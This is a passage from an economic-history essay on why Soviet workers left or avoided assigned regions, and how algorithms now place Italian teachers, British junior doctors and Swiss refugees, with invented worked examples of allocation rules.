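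Granick infers the leaders' aims mainly from what the economy achieved, so the argument needs other support. The government promoted the Shchekino method for years and rewrote the rules to help it spread, which is odd if it was willing to tolerate the surplus of workers. The ministries that took back the savings also had ordinary reasons, such as unbudgeted wages at a new plant. Perhaps the leadership wanted higher productivity without unemployment, and left the ministries to deal with the conflict between the two aims.

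The CIA's *USSR* (1987), a secret assessment of Gorbachev's plans to modernize industry, attributed the long decline in labour discipline to secure jobs and fairly equal wages. But job security mattered a great deal to workers, because the state paid no unemployment benefit and a job often came with a home. The people who left Shchekino in 1968 had several thousand vacancies at a new factory next door, so the experiment did not show what would have happened to them in a town without one.

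## Recruits who did not stay in Siberia and the North

Many Soviet factories kept spare workers, yet Siberia and the North never had enough. After quitting became legal again in 1956, the state had to attract workers to these regions and give them a reason to stay. It found recruits for many of its projects, but large numbers went home within a few years, some within weeks.

### What the state offered

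Under Stalin, prisoners had done much of this work. In the Arctic coal town of Vorkuta, a privileged group of hired workers replaced them in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *The Switch from the Forced Labour to the Hired Employment*.

The main privilege was higher pay. By the 1970s the state paid up to twice the normal wage in the harshest regions. It also paid a personal supplement that grew with length of service, up to 80 percent of basic pay in most of the Far North and 100 percent in places such as Chukotka, opposite Alaska. People who went north on contract could keep their flats at home, so Muscovites did not have to give up the right to live in Moscow.

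Recruitment contracts came with free travel and a cash grant. Stravinskienė (2017), in *Organized Labour Migration of Lithuania's Inhabitants to the Soviet Union*, lists what a family received for moving to the Virgin Lands, the steppe that Khrushchev wanted to plough up for grain. The head of the family got 600 roubles and each other member 200, and they could borrow 15,000 for a house. (These were the roubles in use before 1961, worth a tenth of the later ones.)

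The terms could be much better for skilled people. A Lithuanian engineer signed up for three years on the Baikal–Amur Mainline, a railway built across eastern Siberia between 1974 and 1989. The ministry promised him 1,000 roubles a month, three or four times his old pay. It also promised him the right to buy a car and a flat when he returned to Lithuania, so the flat was in effect a reward for leaving Siberia.

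### Organized recruitment after 1955

The Soviet leadership abolished labour mobilization in March 1955, when the state stopped drafting teenagers into vocational schools. Sokolov writes that it also abolished organized recruitment that month, but this can't be right, because recruiters were still at work three decades later.

According to Ellman's encyclopedia article *Administration for Organized Recruitment*, the number of recruits fell from about 600,000 a year in 1951–55 to 100,000 a year in 1966–70. Chernysheva's *Organized recruitment of workers at enterprises and construction sites of the Urals* (2016) found that recruitment in the Kirov region, north-east of Moscow, picked up again in early 1956, a year after it had supposedly been abolished. Lithuania sent workers to other republics until 1987. In *Organizational Recruitment and Resettlement of Workers*, Lukianets (2018) counts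 4.7 million contracts in Ukraine between 1947 and 1989, about 3 million of them for jobs inside the republic.

Officials in Moscow set quotas for the recruiters, who therefore had little reason to be choosy. Some Lithuanians collected the grant, came home before the contract ended and signed another one. One family did this four times, changing only the place where they signed.

Lithuania sent about 75,000 people altogether, 57,000 of them by 1965. In 1969, about 1,000 more people returned from Kazakhstan than went there. Some of those who returned had presumably served their full term, so we cannot tell from this how many broke their contracts. Lukianets also reports that some recruits on Ukrainian contracts left early. A more exact record survives for one farm in the Virgin Lands.

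### A year on a Virgin Lands farm

About half a million people went to the Virgin Lands on vouchers from the Komsomol, the party's youth league, 350,000 of them in the first three years (Andreenkov 2017, *The "Virgin Project" of 1954*). Prishchepov et al. (2015) compare the campaign to the mass mobilization of the 1930s, without the terror or the large-scale forced labour. But while the authorities let some deported peoples return home after 1956, they kept the Crimean Tatars and Volga Germans there because the programme needed them (*Virgin Lands Campaign*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History).

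The state farm Enthusiast opened in northern Kazakhstan in March 1954. *Labour Turnover on Virgin Lands State Farms* (Nobe 2022) uses a list of everyone who left the farm between 1 January and 15 November 1955. The farm began the year with 365 workers. Another 235 joined and 186 left, although quitting without permission was still a crime.

| Recorded reason | People who left | Average stay in days |
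|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another organization | 64 | 237 |
| Own wish | 33 | 202 |
| Family circumstances | 31 | 275 |
| Ran away | 19 | 227 |
| Military service | 16 | 444 |
| Illness, death, study and other reasons | 23 | – |

More than a quarter of those who left had stayed 90 days or less, and one driver left after two days. The young men who left for the army had stayed longest. Nobe suggests they could not easily leave before their call-up, or were filling the time until it came.

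Some of the 64 who transferred may have gone to a neighbouring farm, so the region may have lost fewer than 186 people. Drought and a poor harvest also made it a bad year. But Enthusiast had 5.8 square metres of living space per resident, compared with an average of 4.1 across the seven new farms in its zone, so other farms may well have lost people faster.

Housing was also the reason many settlers had come. In the Orenburg region, on the Russian side of the steppe, 58.9 percent of applicants gave it as their main reason, according to *"Housing Problem" on Virgin Soil* (Kuznetsova, 2020). The new farms there completed 7.7 percent of their housing plan in 1954 and 22.6 percent in 1956. People lived in tents, which they called "green cottages", or in wagons fitted with stoves and bunks. In 1958, four out of five residents of seven large farms had two to four square metres each, while the planners'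 norm was six to seven.

The state offered loans to settlers who would build their own houses, and repaid 35 percent of each loan for them. By June 1960 the farms had arranged only 17 percent of the loans planned for that year. Kuznetsova cites an earlier historian's explanation that farm directors hardly publicized the loans and often did not care about housing, because they had grain targets to meet. Conditions improved by the mid-1960s, but according to Andreenkov the mass departures had begun in 1956. *Virgin Lands* (Russia's Periphery) adds that after the first wave, even high pay and bonuses attracted few newcomers.

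### Why builders left Siberia

In 1968 a Soviet survey asked builders in newly developed parts of Western Siberia what would persuade them to stay. Comfortable housing was chosen by 39 percent, and higher pay by only 16 percent. Better supplies of food and goods were chosen by 28 percent, and the same share chose better services and opportunities to study. Dolgolyuk reports these answers in *Movement of Personnel in the Siberian Construction Industry*, a study of the 1950s and 1960s. The builders had already come, many of them for the money, so the survey is better evidence of what Siberia lacked than of what would have attracted people there.

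Resignation records are harder to interpret. At Bratskgesstroi, which built the dam at Bratsk, 23.2 percent of those who resigned in 1966–70 blamed the lack of housing. Another 67 percent said they were changing employer, moving away or leaving for family reasons. Dolgolyuk thinks housing was the real motive for most of these people too. That is plausible for workers who moved to an enterprise with a shorter waiting list for housing, but less so for those who went home to look after a parent. In Dolgolyuk's own survey at Bratskgesstroi, which is firmer evidence, workers who were satisfied with their housing were half as likely to be thinking of leaving.

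Lack of child care was a reason for leaving mainly among women. In Novosibirsk in 1965, 10.8 percent of the women who resigned from building organizations said they could not get a nursery place, compared with 0.6 percent of the men. At the Ust-Ilimsk dam, the number of people who could not place their children rose from 300 in 1966 to 970 in 1967. Planners had used the child care norms for long-settled areas, although the builders were young and had more children than people in those areas.

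Some of these shortages were deliberate. The designers of the workers' settlements for the Irkutsk dam knowingly underestimated family size, which reduced the number of homes and clubs they had to provide. The builders then completed even fewer.

Pay still mattered. Of the more than 700 Lithuanians working elsewhere in the Soviet Union who changed jobs in 1968, 243 did so because of low pay or badly organized work, and 162 because of poor living conditions. Zaslavskaya (1969), in *Ways of Controlling Labour Movement and Employment in the Rural Economy*, also found pay among the best predictors of movement from the countryside, along with schools, medical staff, consumer goods and climate. For state farms, six measures of living conditions accounted for 75 percent of the differences between 61 Russian regions. Zaslavskaya's team had chosen those six from several dozen, so the fit would be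 weaker on new data, and the team was still testing the result.

### Why higher pay bought only a few years

A worker could spend northern wages anywhere, but could use a local flat or nursery only by staying. Suppose he is saving 6,500 roubles for the down payment on a cooperative flat. At 180 roubles a month, he needs about three years in the North. If the state raises his pay so that he can save 270 a month, he needs only about two.

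A larger supplement could therefore shorten the stay of someone saving for a fixed goal. With little to buy in the shops, he could save more easily and had less reason to remain afterwards. Supplements that grew with length of service encouraged workers to stay, and some kept putting off their return. But a worker whose family lived in one dormitory room had a strong reason to leave as soon as he had enough money.

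A local flat, by contrast, gave workers a reason to stay. At Glavkrasnoyarskstroi, a large building organization in Krasnoyarsk, one worker in five planned to stay at least until they got one. Some may have left afterwards, but by then they had a flat to lose.

### Villagers who would not leave Central Asia

By the 1970s planners could see that workers would soon be scarce everywhere except Central Asia. Feshbach (1977) observed that the collective farms had few people to spare. The CIA's *The Soviet Labor Market in the 1980s* projected that the working-age population would grow by less than 5 million between 1981 and 1990, after growing by 23 million in the previous decade. In Central Asia families were large, and planners saw a surplus of rural labour that they could train for factories in Russia and Siberia.

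Artemy Kalinovsky, a historian of Soviet Tajikistan, writes in an essay for the German history site Zeitgeschichte-online that some young men went to Siberia, but far too few to make a difference. He adds that factories in Central Asia's own cities also had trouble recruiting local people, and that part of the supposed labor surplus never existed because planners had overestimated how much of the cotton harvest machines would take over.

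When Soviet sociologists then asked young villagers what they wanted, most of the men, and even more of the women, said they did not want an industrial job or a life far from their extended families. Some planners concluded that the state should build small factories in the villages and pay for young people to study elsewhere. Others, including the ethnographer Iulian Bromlei, thought Central Asians were too different. In the 1980s this view gave officials who were short of money a convenient reason to refuse a new factory.

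Kalinovsky accepts that family duty mattered but adds an economic explanation. Since Stalin's death, villages had gained electricity, running water and health care, and families could sell produce from their plots. A young man who left would have given up his share of these benefits, often to live in a dormitory.

After 1991 many of these services collapsed, and people began to leave in large numbers. At one point the money migrants sent home from Russia equalled half of Tajikistan's GDP. Culture cannot have been the whole reason people had stayed home before, because it had not changed completely in a decade. But many of the new migrants were supporting families at home, whereas the planners had wanted people to settle in Siberia for good. The cultural explanation may therefore be partly right about why people did not settle there, though it was wrong about their willingness to go away for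 work.

During the war, the state forced hundreds of thousands of Central Asian peasants to move to eastern towns, and the leaders of their republics demanded their return, according to *The Labor System in Crisis*.

### The North after 1991

The end of central planning was a rough test of how many people lived in the North only because of Soviet wage supplements and subsidized supplies. People left mainly where work and supplies had depended on Moscow's money. Between the censuses of 1989 and 2002, Chukotka's population fell by about two-thirds, from roughly 160,000 to 54,000, and the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of Siberia, lost more than half of its people. Over the same period, the population of Khanty-Mansi, the centre of the West Siberian oil industry, grew by more than a tenth, although its winters are also severe.

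The losses do not directly measure how many people were misplaced. Some who left would have stayed if the whole economy had not collapsed at the same time. Others wanted to leave but could not, because the inflation of 1992 wiped out the savings they had meant to spend on a flat further south.

### Whether planners put too many people in the cold

Fiona Hill and Clifford Gaddy make the broadest case against Soviet settlement policy in *The Siberian Curse* (2003). They measure how cold a country is for its residents by averaging January temperatures across places, weighted by population. If six million people live at −10°C and four million at −20°C, the average is −14°C. If a million people move from the colder place to the warmer one, the average rises to −13°C.

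By this measure Russia became about a degree colder between 1926 and 1989, while Canada became warmer. Hill and Gaddy argue that Soviet planners built large cities where a market economy would have had small ones or none, and that Russia still pays for this in heating, transport and repairs. They cite an estimate, based on how Canada's population is distributed, that Siberia and the Far East had up to 16 million people too many. They want Russia to help people leave and to rely more on temporary workers to extract Siberia's resources.

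Turnover in the 1950s and 1960s fits their argument, since so many people left when they could. The figure of 16 million is much less secure because it depends on a comparison with Canada. Canadians can trade with a rich neighbour to the south, so they have a reason to live near the border that Russians do not. Soviet planners also moved factories east during the war to keep them from the German army, and those moves count as mistakes in a comparison with peacetime Canada. Even if a city should never have been built where it is, moving its people away may now cost more than heating their homes.

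Some of them also no longer want to leave. In *Settlers on the Edge* (2008), the anthropologist Niobe Thompson describes people who moved to Chukotka from other parts of the Soviet Union, often for the money, and came to regard it as home.

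## Teachers, doctors and refugees placed by algorithm

Soviet commissions placed graduates using lists that gave little more than a job title, a wage and perhaps a dormitory bed. A modern ministry can put every vacancy and every applicant into one database and let a program match them. Italy did this for teachers in 2016, Britain does it for new doctors, and Switzerland tested it on refugees from 2020 to 2023. Many people placed this way still wanted to be elsewhere, but they could go to court, complain to Parliament or turn the job down.

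### Italy's teachers

A 2015 reform called *La Buona Scuola* ("the good school") gave permanent jobs to many Italian teachers who had been on temporary contracts. The business news site FIRSTonline reports that most teachers hired in 2015–16 went to schools in the north, which had many unfilled posts. In 2016 the education ministry used an algorithm to transfer teachers. The algorithm was supposed to follow a ranking of the applicants, but it sent thousands to the wrong posts, according to *Italy*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. The ministry later dropped the algorithm.

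Some teachers would have ended up far from home even if the program had worked correctly, because the vacancies were in the north. Others lost a post they should have had because of the program's errors. A teacher sent from Calabria to Lombardy could not tell which had happened to her without knowing how the program assigned posts.

Teachers and their unions therefore asked to see the code. In March 2017 an administrative court in Rome ruled that the source code counted as an administrative document, which the ministry had to disclose. In judgment no. 2270 (2019), on a case from Puglia, the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that officials could use an algorithm but required them to be able to explain its rule so that a judge could check it. In December the ministry lost a case from Calabria. The Consiglio di Stato's judgment no. 8472 (2019) held that nobody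 could understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. The court also held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for such a decision.

Many teachers waited until they could transfer. Some of the new recruits could not request a transfer for three years, the same period a Soviet graduate had to stay in an assigned post. When the three years were up, so many asked to move closer to home that FIRSTonline expected northern schools to run short of teachers and go back to hiring on temporary contracts. Many early retirements added to the shortage.

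Italian teachers also have a quicker legal way home. They can apply for a one-year posting in another province, and those who care for a seriously disabled relative get priority. This priority helps people with a real need but also gives others a reason to fake one, as did the medical certificates that excused Soviet graduates.

Transfers are still common. Bruno's *Professors with suitcases* reports that in a later round, 59,000 teachers changed school, role or province, and about 47,000 posts remained vacant. Many of these teachers may have moved only a few streets, so the figure does not show how many were going home.

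A new program also made errors. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* describes teachers who lost posts to colleagues with lower scores, and others who applied to teach a subject but were assigned to learning support. Some were left without a job or salary, and some went to court.

### Britain's new doctors

The UK Foundation Programme is the two years of hospital work that follow medical school. Applicants rank 18 "foundation schools", groups of hospitals that each cover an area as large as Yorkshire or Scotland. They then rank the jobs within the school they get.

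Until 2023 each applicant had a score based on medical school marks and a test of judgement in difficult situations at work. *What was looked at*, a consultation document from the UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO), describes the old rule. The office placed the applicant with the highest score first, and anyone whose first choice was full got the next available foundation school on their list.

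*Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) argued that neither part of the score was fit for purpose. Students from ethnic minorities consistently did worse on the judgement test, and the ranking encouraged students to compete when the health service needed them to work as a team. In 2023 the office consulted on a change and received more than 14,500 responses, two-thirds of them in favour.

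Since 2024 a computer has given each applicant a random rank, which applicants do not see when they list their choices of school. UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* explains that the computer goes through the applicants twice in rank order. The first time, it gives each applicant their first choice, or skips them if that school is full. The second time, it places each skipped applicant in the school highest on their list that still has room.

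### Three doctors and three cities

In this invented example, London, Bristol and Derby have one post each. Amira has the best rank, Ben is second and Chloe is third.

| Applicant | True preferences | Old rule | New rule | New rule, if Ben puts Bristol first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | London, Bristol, Derby | London | London | London |
| Ben | London, Bristol, Derby | Bristol | Derby | Bristol |
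| Chloe | Bristol, London, Derby | Derby | Bristol | Derby |

Under the old rule, Ben gets the post he most prefers among those still available when his turn comes. Nobody can get a better post by misstating their preferences, so economists call the rule strategy-proof.

The new rule gives two people their first choice instead of one, as intended. But while the program is skipping Ben, it gives Bristol to Chloe, and Ben ends up with his last choice. He would have got Bristol if he had pretended to prefer it, so the new rule is not strategy-proof.

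Real applicants do not know their rank, so they have to guess. In 2026 London had 2.31 first-choice applicants for each place left after the office had placed people with special circumstances, so each had about a 43 percent chance. Kent, Surrey and Sussex had fewer first-choice applicants than places, so anyone who put it first was practically certain to get in. Suppose a student values London at 10, Kent at 7 and whatever she would get in the second pass at 3. If she puts London first, she can expect 0.43 × 10 + 0.57 × 3, or about 6. She does better by putting Kent first, which gives her an almost certain 7.

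### First choices and last choices

The table uses UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026). The last row is the remainder after adding up all the other choices.

| Percentage of applicants who got | 2023 (old rule) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their first choice | 71.0 | 75.4 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| One of their top two | 85.6 | 82.9 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| One of their top five | 95.0 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 94.9 |
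| Their last choice | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In 2024 more people got their first choice, as in the example, but fewer got one of their top two or top five. *Here, there and everywhere* (Ireland, 2024), an article in the British Medical Association's magazine, describes a student in Manchester who learned on the morning of her final exam that she had got the last of her 18 choices, Northern Ireland. She had ranked West Midlands North, where she could have lived at home, about fourth. That region had 429 places and 169 first-choice applicants, so she would have got in if she had put it first.

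The number of people who got their last choice rose from about one to about 36 in a year. The Association correctly calculated this as a 37-fold increase, which makes it sound worse than it was. By 2026 the number was back to about one. In 2024, 740 people got none of their top five choices, according to the Doctors' Association UK's statement *Frustration as 25% of medical students not allocated first choice foundation school*.

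The share who got their first choice in 2024 was also lower than the 79.5 percent the office's model had predicted. The model used lists from 2022, when applicants knew their scores and many with low scores avoided popular regions. Applicants in 2024 didn't have that information, so more of them may have tried for London.

The program itself did what its designers intended. UKFPO's *UK Foundation Programme 2027 First preference ratios* (2026) lists places and first choices by region. In 2024, the oversubscribed regions together had 2,385 more first-choice applicants than places. That is 24.6 percent of the 9,702 applicants, exactly the share who missed their first choice, so no rule could have given more people the region they ranked first.

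The allocation rule did not change in 2025, so the eight-point rise in the share of people who got their first choice came from changes in the places available and in how people ranked them. London gained 158 places, while the number of people who put it first fell from 2,610 to 2,200. If London had been as popular as in 2024, up to 660 more people would have missed their first choice, which would have cancelled about six of the eight points.

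Fewer students may have wanted to live in London that year, or they may have learned to choose places they were more likely to get. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors' Foundation Programme* (2026), Peter Prinsley, a surgeon and Labour MP, said a high rate of students getting their first choice partly reflects students "lowering their ambition". The lists can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because a student who has given up on London submits the same list as one who never wanted to go there. The number of students who put London first rose again in 2026, to 2,484.

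In the same debate the care minister, Stephen Kinnock, defended the system by pointing out that 82 percent of applicants got their first choice in 2026, compared with 71 percent in 2023. But 2023 was the worst year since at least 2017, and under the old rule the figure had reached 78 percent in 2019. The 2026 figure also leaves out 738 people, mostly graduates of foreign medical schools, whom a new law had put behind British graduates. They went on a reserve list, according to UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*. Including them lowers the figure for that round to 77 percent.

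### Applicants who misstate their preferences for nothing

A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to misstate preferences, but some people do it anyway. The economists Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found unusually clear evidence of this among applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel.

Since 2014 these applicants have used a central match based on a rule called deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies to the top programme on their list. The programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A programme can drop an applicant it has kept if one it ranks higher applies later, and this continues until there are no more rejections. Applicants lose nothing by trying a popular programme first, because the next one will consider them as if they had applied there from the start.

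Researchers usually can't tell whether people are misstating their preferences, because they don't know the true ones. In Israel, some programmes offered the same course with and without funding, and applicants ranked the two separately. Hardly anyone would rather study without the money, but *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* reports that applicants often stated a preference for the unfunded version. They could not gain by doing this, and some risked losing a grant.

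The problem occurs in more than one country. In *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues reviewed evidence from several markets and found that a substantial percentage of people misstated their preferences under deferred acceptance. Misstatement was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expected stronger competition. In a laboratory experiment, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer also found that people misstated their preferences more when they expected to be less desirable to the programmes. Applicants may leave a funded place off the list because they are sure they won't get it, or because they think an ambitious choice will count against them.

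British medical students did something similar under the old rule. Ireland writes that students with low scores commonly ranked less popular regions higher to improve their chances. This couldn't get them a better region, because the old rule would have given them the best one available anyway. But the same score also decided who got which job within the region. One student with a low score sensibly chose a less popular region because she cared more about the job than the place. The old rule was strategy-proof if students cared only about the region, but not if they also cared about the job.

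An allocator therefore cannot assume that applicants' lists show what they want, even if the rule gives them no reason to lie. Applicants may misunderstand the rule or doubt that officials will follow it.

### Couples, carers and people who say no

Soviet students married to avoid being sent far away. In Britain, any two applicants can link their applications and go to the same region without marrying, but the program uses the worse of their two ranks. So if someone applying to London alone has a 43 percent chance, a linked pair has only about 19 percent (0.43 × 0.43). If no region has two places left when the pair's turn comes, the program breaks the link and restarts the whole allocation.

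People with special circumstances can ask for a particular region before the main allocation. They include parents, carers, people with a disability or serious illness, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds. Under stricter rules for 2027, UKFPO lets parents and people with health conditions claim only the region around their medical school or, if they apply by another route, the one where they already live. It has also stopped accepting tenancy agreements as proof of address. It gives no reason, but a tenancy agreement is easy to arrange with a friend, much as Soviet families could register a grandmother who lived elsewhere.

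Stricter rules also exclude people with a real need. DAUK's *Proposals for reform of the UK Foundation Programme* points out that an applicant's medical school may be far from the family they look after, and that someone who shares the care of a relative may not count as the "primary carer".

British doctors have no equivalent of the legal flat swaps open to Soviet tenants, and cannot exchange posts with each other. The student sent to Northern Ireland said she would take any other region and was sure that someone would exchange with her. The British Medical Association proposed an anonymous national job exchange in *UK Foundation Programme recruitment*. It also wanted the program to give more weight to placing applicants in one of their top five choices, and to draw new ranks at each stage so that someone unlucky at one stage would not also be last to pick a job. For now, doctors can transfer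 between regions only if their circumstances have changed since they applied, according to Scotland Deanery's *Inter-Foundation School Transfers (IFST)*.

Some graduates refuse to go. A friend of the Manchester student withdrew from the programme. Prinsley told Parliament about a medical graduate who came top of the whole of Cambridge University, was offered a post in Northern Ireland and became a business consultant instead. There is no published count of such refusals, and the office's regional figures leave out people who withdraw before the allocation.

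The government has promised a review but has not set a date. Three medical schools could already place some of their students locally, and in April 2026 the government said it would extend this to students from disadvantaged backgrounds across the country. From 2027 the office will tell applicants their rank, but only at the end of the process. Students at the Association's 2024 conference had asked to be told their rank before they made their lists, when it could have helped them choose.

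### How a computer chooses a canton

Swiss officials do not ask refugees where they would like to live, so refugees cannot misreport their preferences. The state distributes them among 26 cantons roughly in proportion to population and spreads each large nationality across the country in the same way. Within these quotas, officials normally choose each person's canton without knowing where that person is likely to find work.

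GeoMatch, a tool developed by researchers at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, estimates how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work in each Swiss canton. It has a separate statistical model for each canton, which uses the refugee's age, sex, marital status, nationality, native language, date of arrival and family size. The program averages the estimates for the adults in a family, then recommends a canton, aiming to maximize total employment. Because families arrive one at a time, it also simulates future arrivals and tries to save scarce places for people who will need them more.

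The assignment with the highest total does not always put each family in its best canton. Suppose two cantons have one place each. The program predicts that the first family would work 40 percent of the time in canton A and 30 percent in canton B, and that the second would work 35 percent in A and 15 percent in B. Both would do better in A, but the two percentages add up to 65 if the second family goes there and 55 if the first does, so the program sends the first family to B.

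Early estimates of the benefits came from simulations on past arrivals. GeoMatch's developers reported employment gains of roughly 40 to 70 percent in *Science* in 2018. Annie MOORE, a similar program built for an American resettlement agency, had estimated gains of 22 to 38 percent in its developers' tests.

### What the Swiss trial found

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomized trial of this kind of matching. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each eligible family or individual either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Placement officers saw each recommendation but not its source, and followed it 97 percent of the time. Each group had a separate but identical set of places, so GeoMatch could not do better just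 by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

| | Without GeoMatch | Gain with GeoMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first three years in work, all 2,000 cases | 22.3% | 2.2 points |
| The same, arrivals in 2022–23 only | 22.3% | 3.9 points |
| Cases with an adult in work after three years | 47.7% | 5.2 points |

The main result is a relative gain of about 10 percent, much smaller than in the simulations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33 percentage points. The tool made no detectable difference for people who arrived in 2020 and 2021. Its models were trained on labour market data from before the pandemic, and their rankings of the best cantons were of little use during it. The larger gain for later arrivals fits this explanation, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

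The comparison with the simulations is also a little unfair to GeoMatch. The trial used an early version that could fill only half the places. Officials had every vacancy in the system, but the Swiss register did not record education, occupation, work experience or knowledge of the local language, which any employer would ask about first.

The tool cost so little that even a small gain was worth having. Bansak and colleagues assume that running it costs about 50 Swiss francs per adult, excluding development, and estimate that the state gained about 1,300 francs per adult over three years from lower benefits and higher contributions. Some of the researchers had developed the tool they were evaluating, but the team registered its main analysis before receiving the employment data.

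### Refugees who move on

In the trial, 5.4 percent of refugees in the group without GeoMatch moved to another canton within three years, and the tool made no measurable difference to that rate. Swiss law restricts moves between cantons, so the low rate does not show that the rest were happy where they were.

In the United States, resettled refugees can move whenever they like. *In Search of Opportunity and Community*, a 2020 study by Mossaad and colleagues, found that those who changed states tended to go where there were more jobs and more people from their own country. It found little evidence that they moved for higher welfare payments. GeoMatch is designed to predict employment, but the Swiss quotas deliberately keep compatriots apart, so even perfect predictions would leave many refugees with a reason to move.

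### Courts, exit and penalties

Soviet courts punished people who left their assigned jobs, and the government kept more than half of its 1974 registration rules secret. Italian teachers, by contrast, took the ministry to court and won, and the judges insisted that the ministry explain the rule its program followed. But the Council of State ruled three years after the transfers, by which time many teachers could already ask to go home. British applicants have less protection, because they can appeal only if the office did not follow its own procedure.

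Leaving is also much easier. A Soviet graduate who refused a post could face prosecution, and a Belarusian one today has to repay the cost of their education. A British graduate who refuses commits no offence and owes nothing extra. But new graduates can legally practise medicine in Britain only in a first-year foundation post, so those who refuse have to change profession, go abroad or apply again. Those who reapply get a new rank, so a graduate who can wait a year has another chance at London.

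Because people can refuse openly, they have less need for false papers or a manager who will hide them. But the state can also lose them altogether, which creates pressure to compel them. In the April debate Jim Shannon, a Northern Irish MP, said that training a doctor costs £230,000 to £327,000. He asked the minister to consider paying students' fees in return for a promise to stay in the health service.

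The Swiss refugees had the least freedom of the three groups. They could not choose their canton or easily leave it, and an ethics board had waived the need for their consent to the trial.

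## Which failures came from missing information and which from incentives

An official who assigns people badly may lack a fact, or may know it and still be unable to get people to comply. To tell these failures apart, it helps to ask whether the allocator knew the relevant fact, whether officials could have checked it if not, and whether people would have done what the plan required if officials had known it. If people would have complied, that points to an information problem; if not, to an incentive problem. Checking matters because officials can often ask for a fact but then have to rely on the word of someone who gains by lying.

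Even if officials know everything and everybody obeys, an assignment can also fail because of a shortage or because the population does not share the planners' goal. Moscow could have kept perfect records on the families waiting for flats and still not have had enough flats. Soviet planners wanted young Central Asians to settle in Siberia, while most young villagers wanted to live near their families. The state could have offered them more money, but it would first have had to decide whether moving them was worth the cost.

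Whether a failure came from missing information or from incentives also depends on the official. A foreman hiding a runaway knew where the runaway was, but the police did not.

### Ana, Boris and two posts

Ana and Boris are invented graduates. There is one post in Moscow and one in Norilsk, a mining city in the Arctic. The numbers show how much each of them values each post.

| | Moscow | Norilsk |
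|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 |
| Boris | 6 | 4 |

If Ana goes to Moscow and Boris to Norilsk, the total is 14. The other way round, it is 8.

Ana wants Moscow so much because she has a sick parent there, and the placement commission gives priority to people with sick parents. If nobody can check, Boris will claim to have one too. If he tells the truth, he gets Norilsk, which is worth 4 to him, while a coin toss between two equal claims gives him 5 on average. The coin toss lowers the average total to 11, and it returns to 14 if the commission can verify medical records.

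Now suppose that Boris can slip away from Norilsk and find unregistered work elsewhere, which is worth 5 to him. Even if the commission knows this, he will leave unless it pays him at least 1 more to stay. It could threaten him instead, but if the police catch only one runaway in ten, the punishment has to be at least as bad for him as losing 10 to keep him there.

Ana and Boris are better off overall if he runs away, with a combined 15 (10 plus 5). The loss falls on the mine and its customers. If his work in Norilsk is worth over 1 more to other people than his work elsewhere would be, the state should pay him to stay. If the difference is less than 1, sending him was a mistake. His departure alone does not show which is true.

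### The test applied to the record

| Failure | Did the allocator know? | Could officials check? | Would knowing have been enough? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police could not find wartime runaways | No | Sometimes, but new employers hid them | Partly | Missing information, which employers had reason to hide |
| War workers kept leaving because of hunger and cold | Yes | Yes | No | Shortage, and a leadership that put other spending first |
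| Farmers avoided collective farm work | Yes | Yes | No | Incentives |
| Moscow outgrew its ceiling | Yes | Yes | No | Incentives of officials and enterprises |
| Couples married or divorced on paper | No | Rarely | Mostly | Information hidden because of incentives |
| Families waited ten years for a flat | Yes | Yes | No | Shortage |
| Graduates got posts that did not suit them | No | Partly, through internships | Often | Missing information |
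| Factories kept surplus workers | Not how many | With difficulty | No | Information hidden because of incentives |
| Builders left Siberia | Yes, by 1968 | Yes | No | Shortage of housing |
| Young Central Asians stayed at home | Not at first | Yes, by asking them | No | A goal they did not share |
| Refugees went to cantons where they were less likely to find work | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Missing information |
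| A program sent Italian teachers to the wrong posts | Yes | Yes | – | A faulty program |

The police would have caught more runaways with a national register that no factory could avoid. But workers would still have tried to leave, for reasons prosecutors had already reported to the leadership. Kragh's four limits on enforcement also divide into problems of information and problems of incentives. Search costs came largely from missing information, but collusion would have continued even if the police had known about it, unless they were willing to act against managers whose factories the state needed.

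Surplus workers are the clearest case of incentives causing missing information, because the ratchet effect gave directors a reason to hide them. After the Shchekino experiment, a better reporting system would have helped only if the ministries had also been bound to keep their promises.

Information can also be lost when nobody is lying. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) makes this point about software companies, where a concern may never affect a decision even though a developer is willing to raise it and a manager is willing to listen. The official lists in Novosibirsk left out what students were good at, and a teacher made up for this by arranging matches in advance. Better forms would have helped there, because the teacher had no reason to hide what he knew.

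Shortage gives people reasons to cheat. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) uses a formula from the economist Yoram Barzel for how long people will queue. If the state sells something for 5 roubles that people would pay 8 for, and they value an hour of their time at 1 rouble, they will queue for up to three hours. The seller gains nothing from the time buyers lose. The gap between the official rent and the market value of a Soviet flat was far larger, and to get a flat people paid bribes and faked divorces as well as waiting.

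The table probably overstates the importance of incentives, because officials recorded rule-breaking. Tribunals counted deserters, but an engineer who served out three years in a post that wasted his training broke no rule and left no record. We therefore know much less about how many bad matches came from missing information.

### Mises, Hayek and Lange

In 1920, before most of the Soviet controls existed, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist state could not calculate rationally. If the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then have no sound way to tell whether building a railway uses up more value than it creates.

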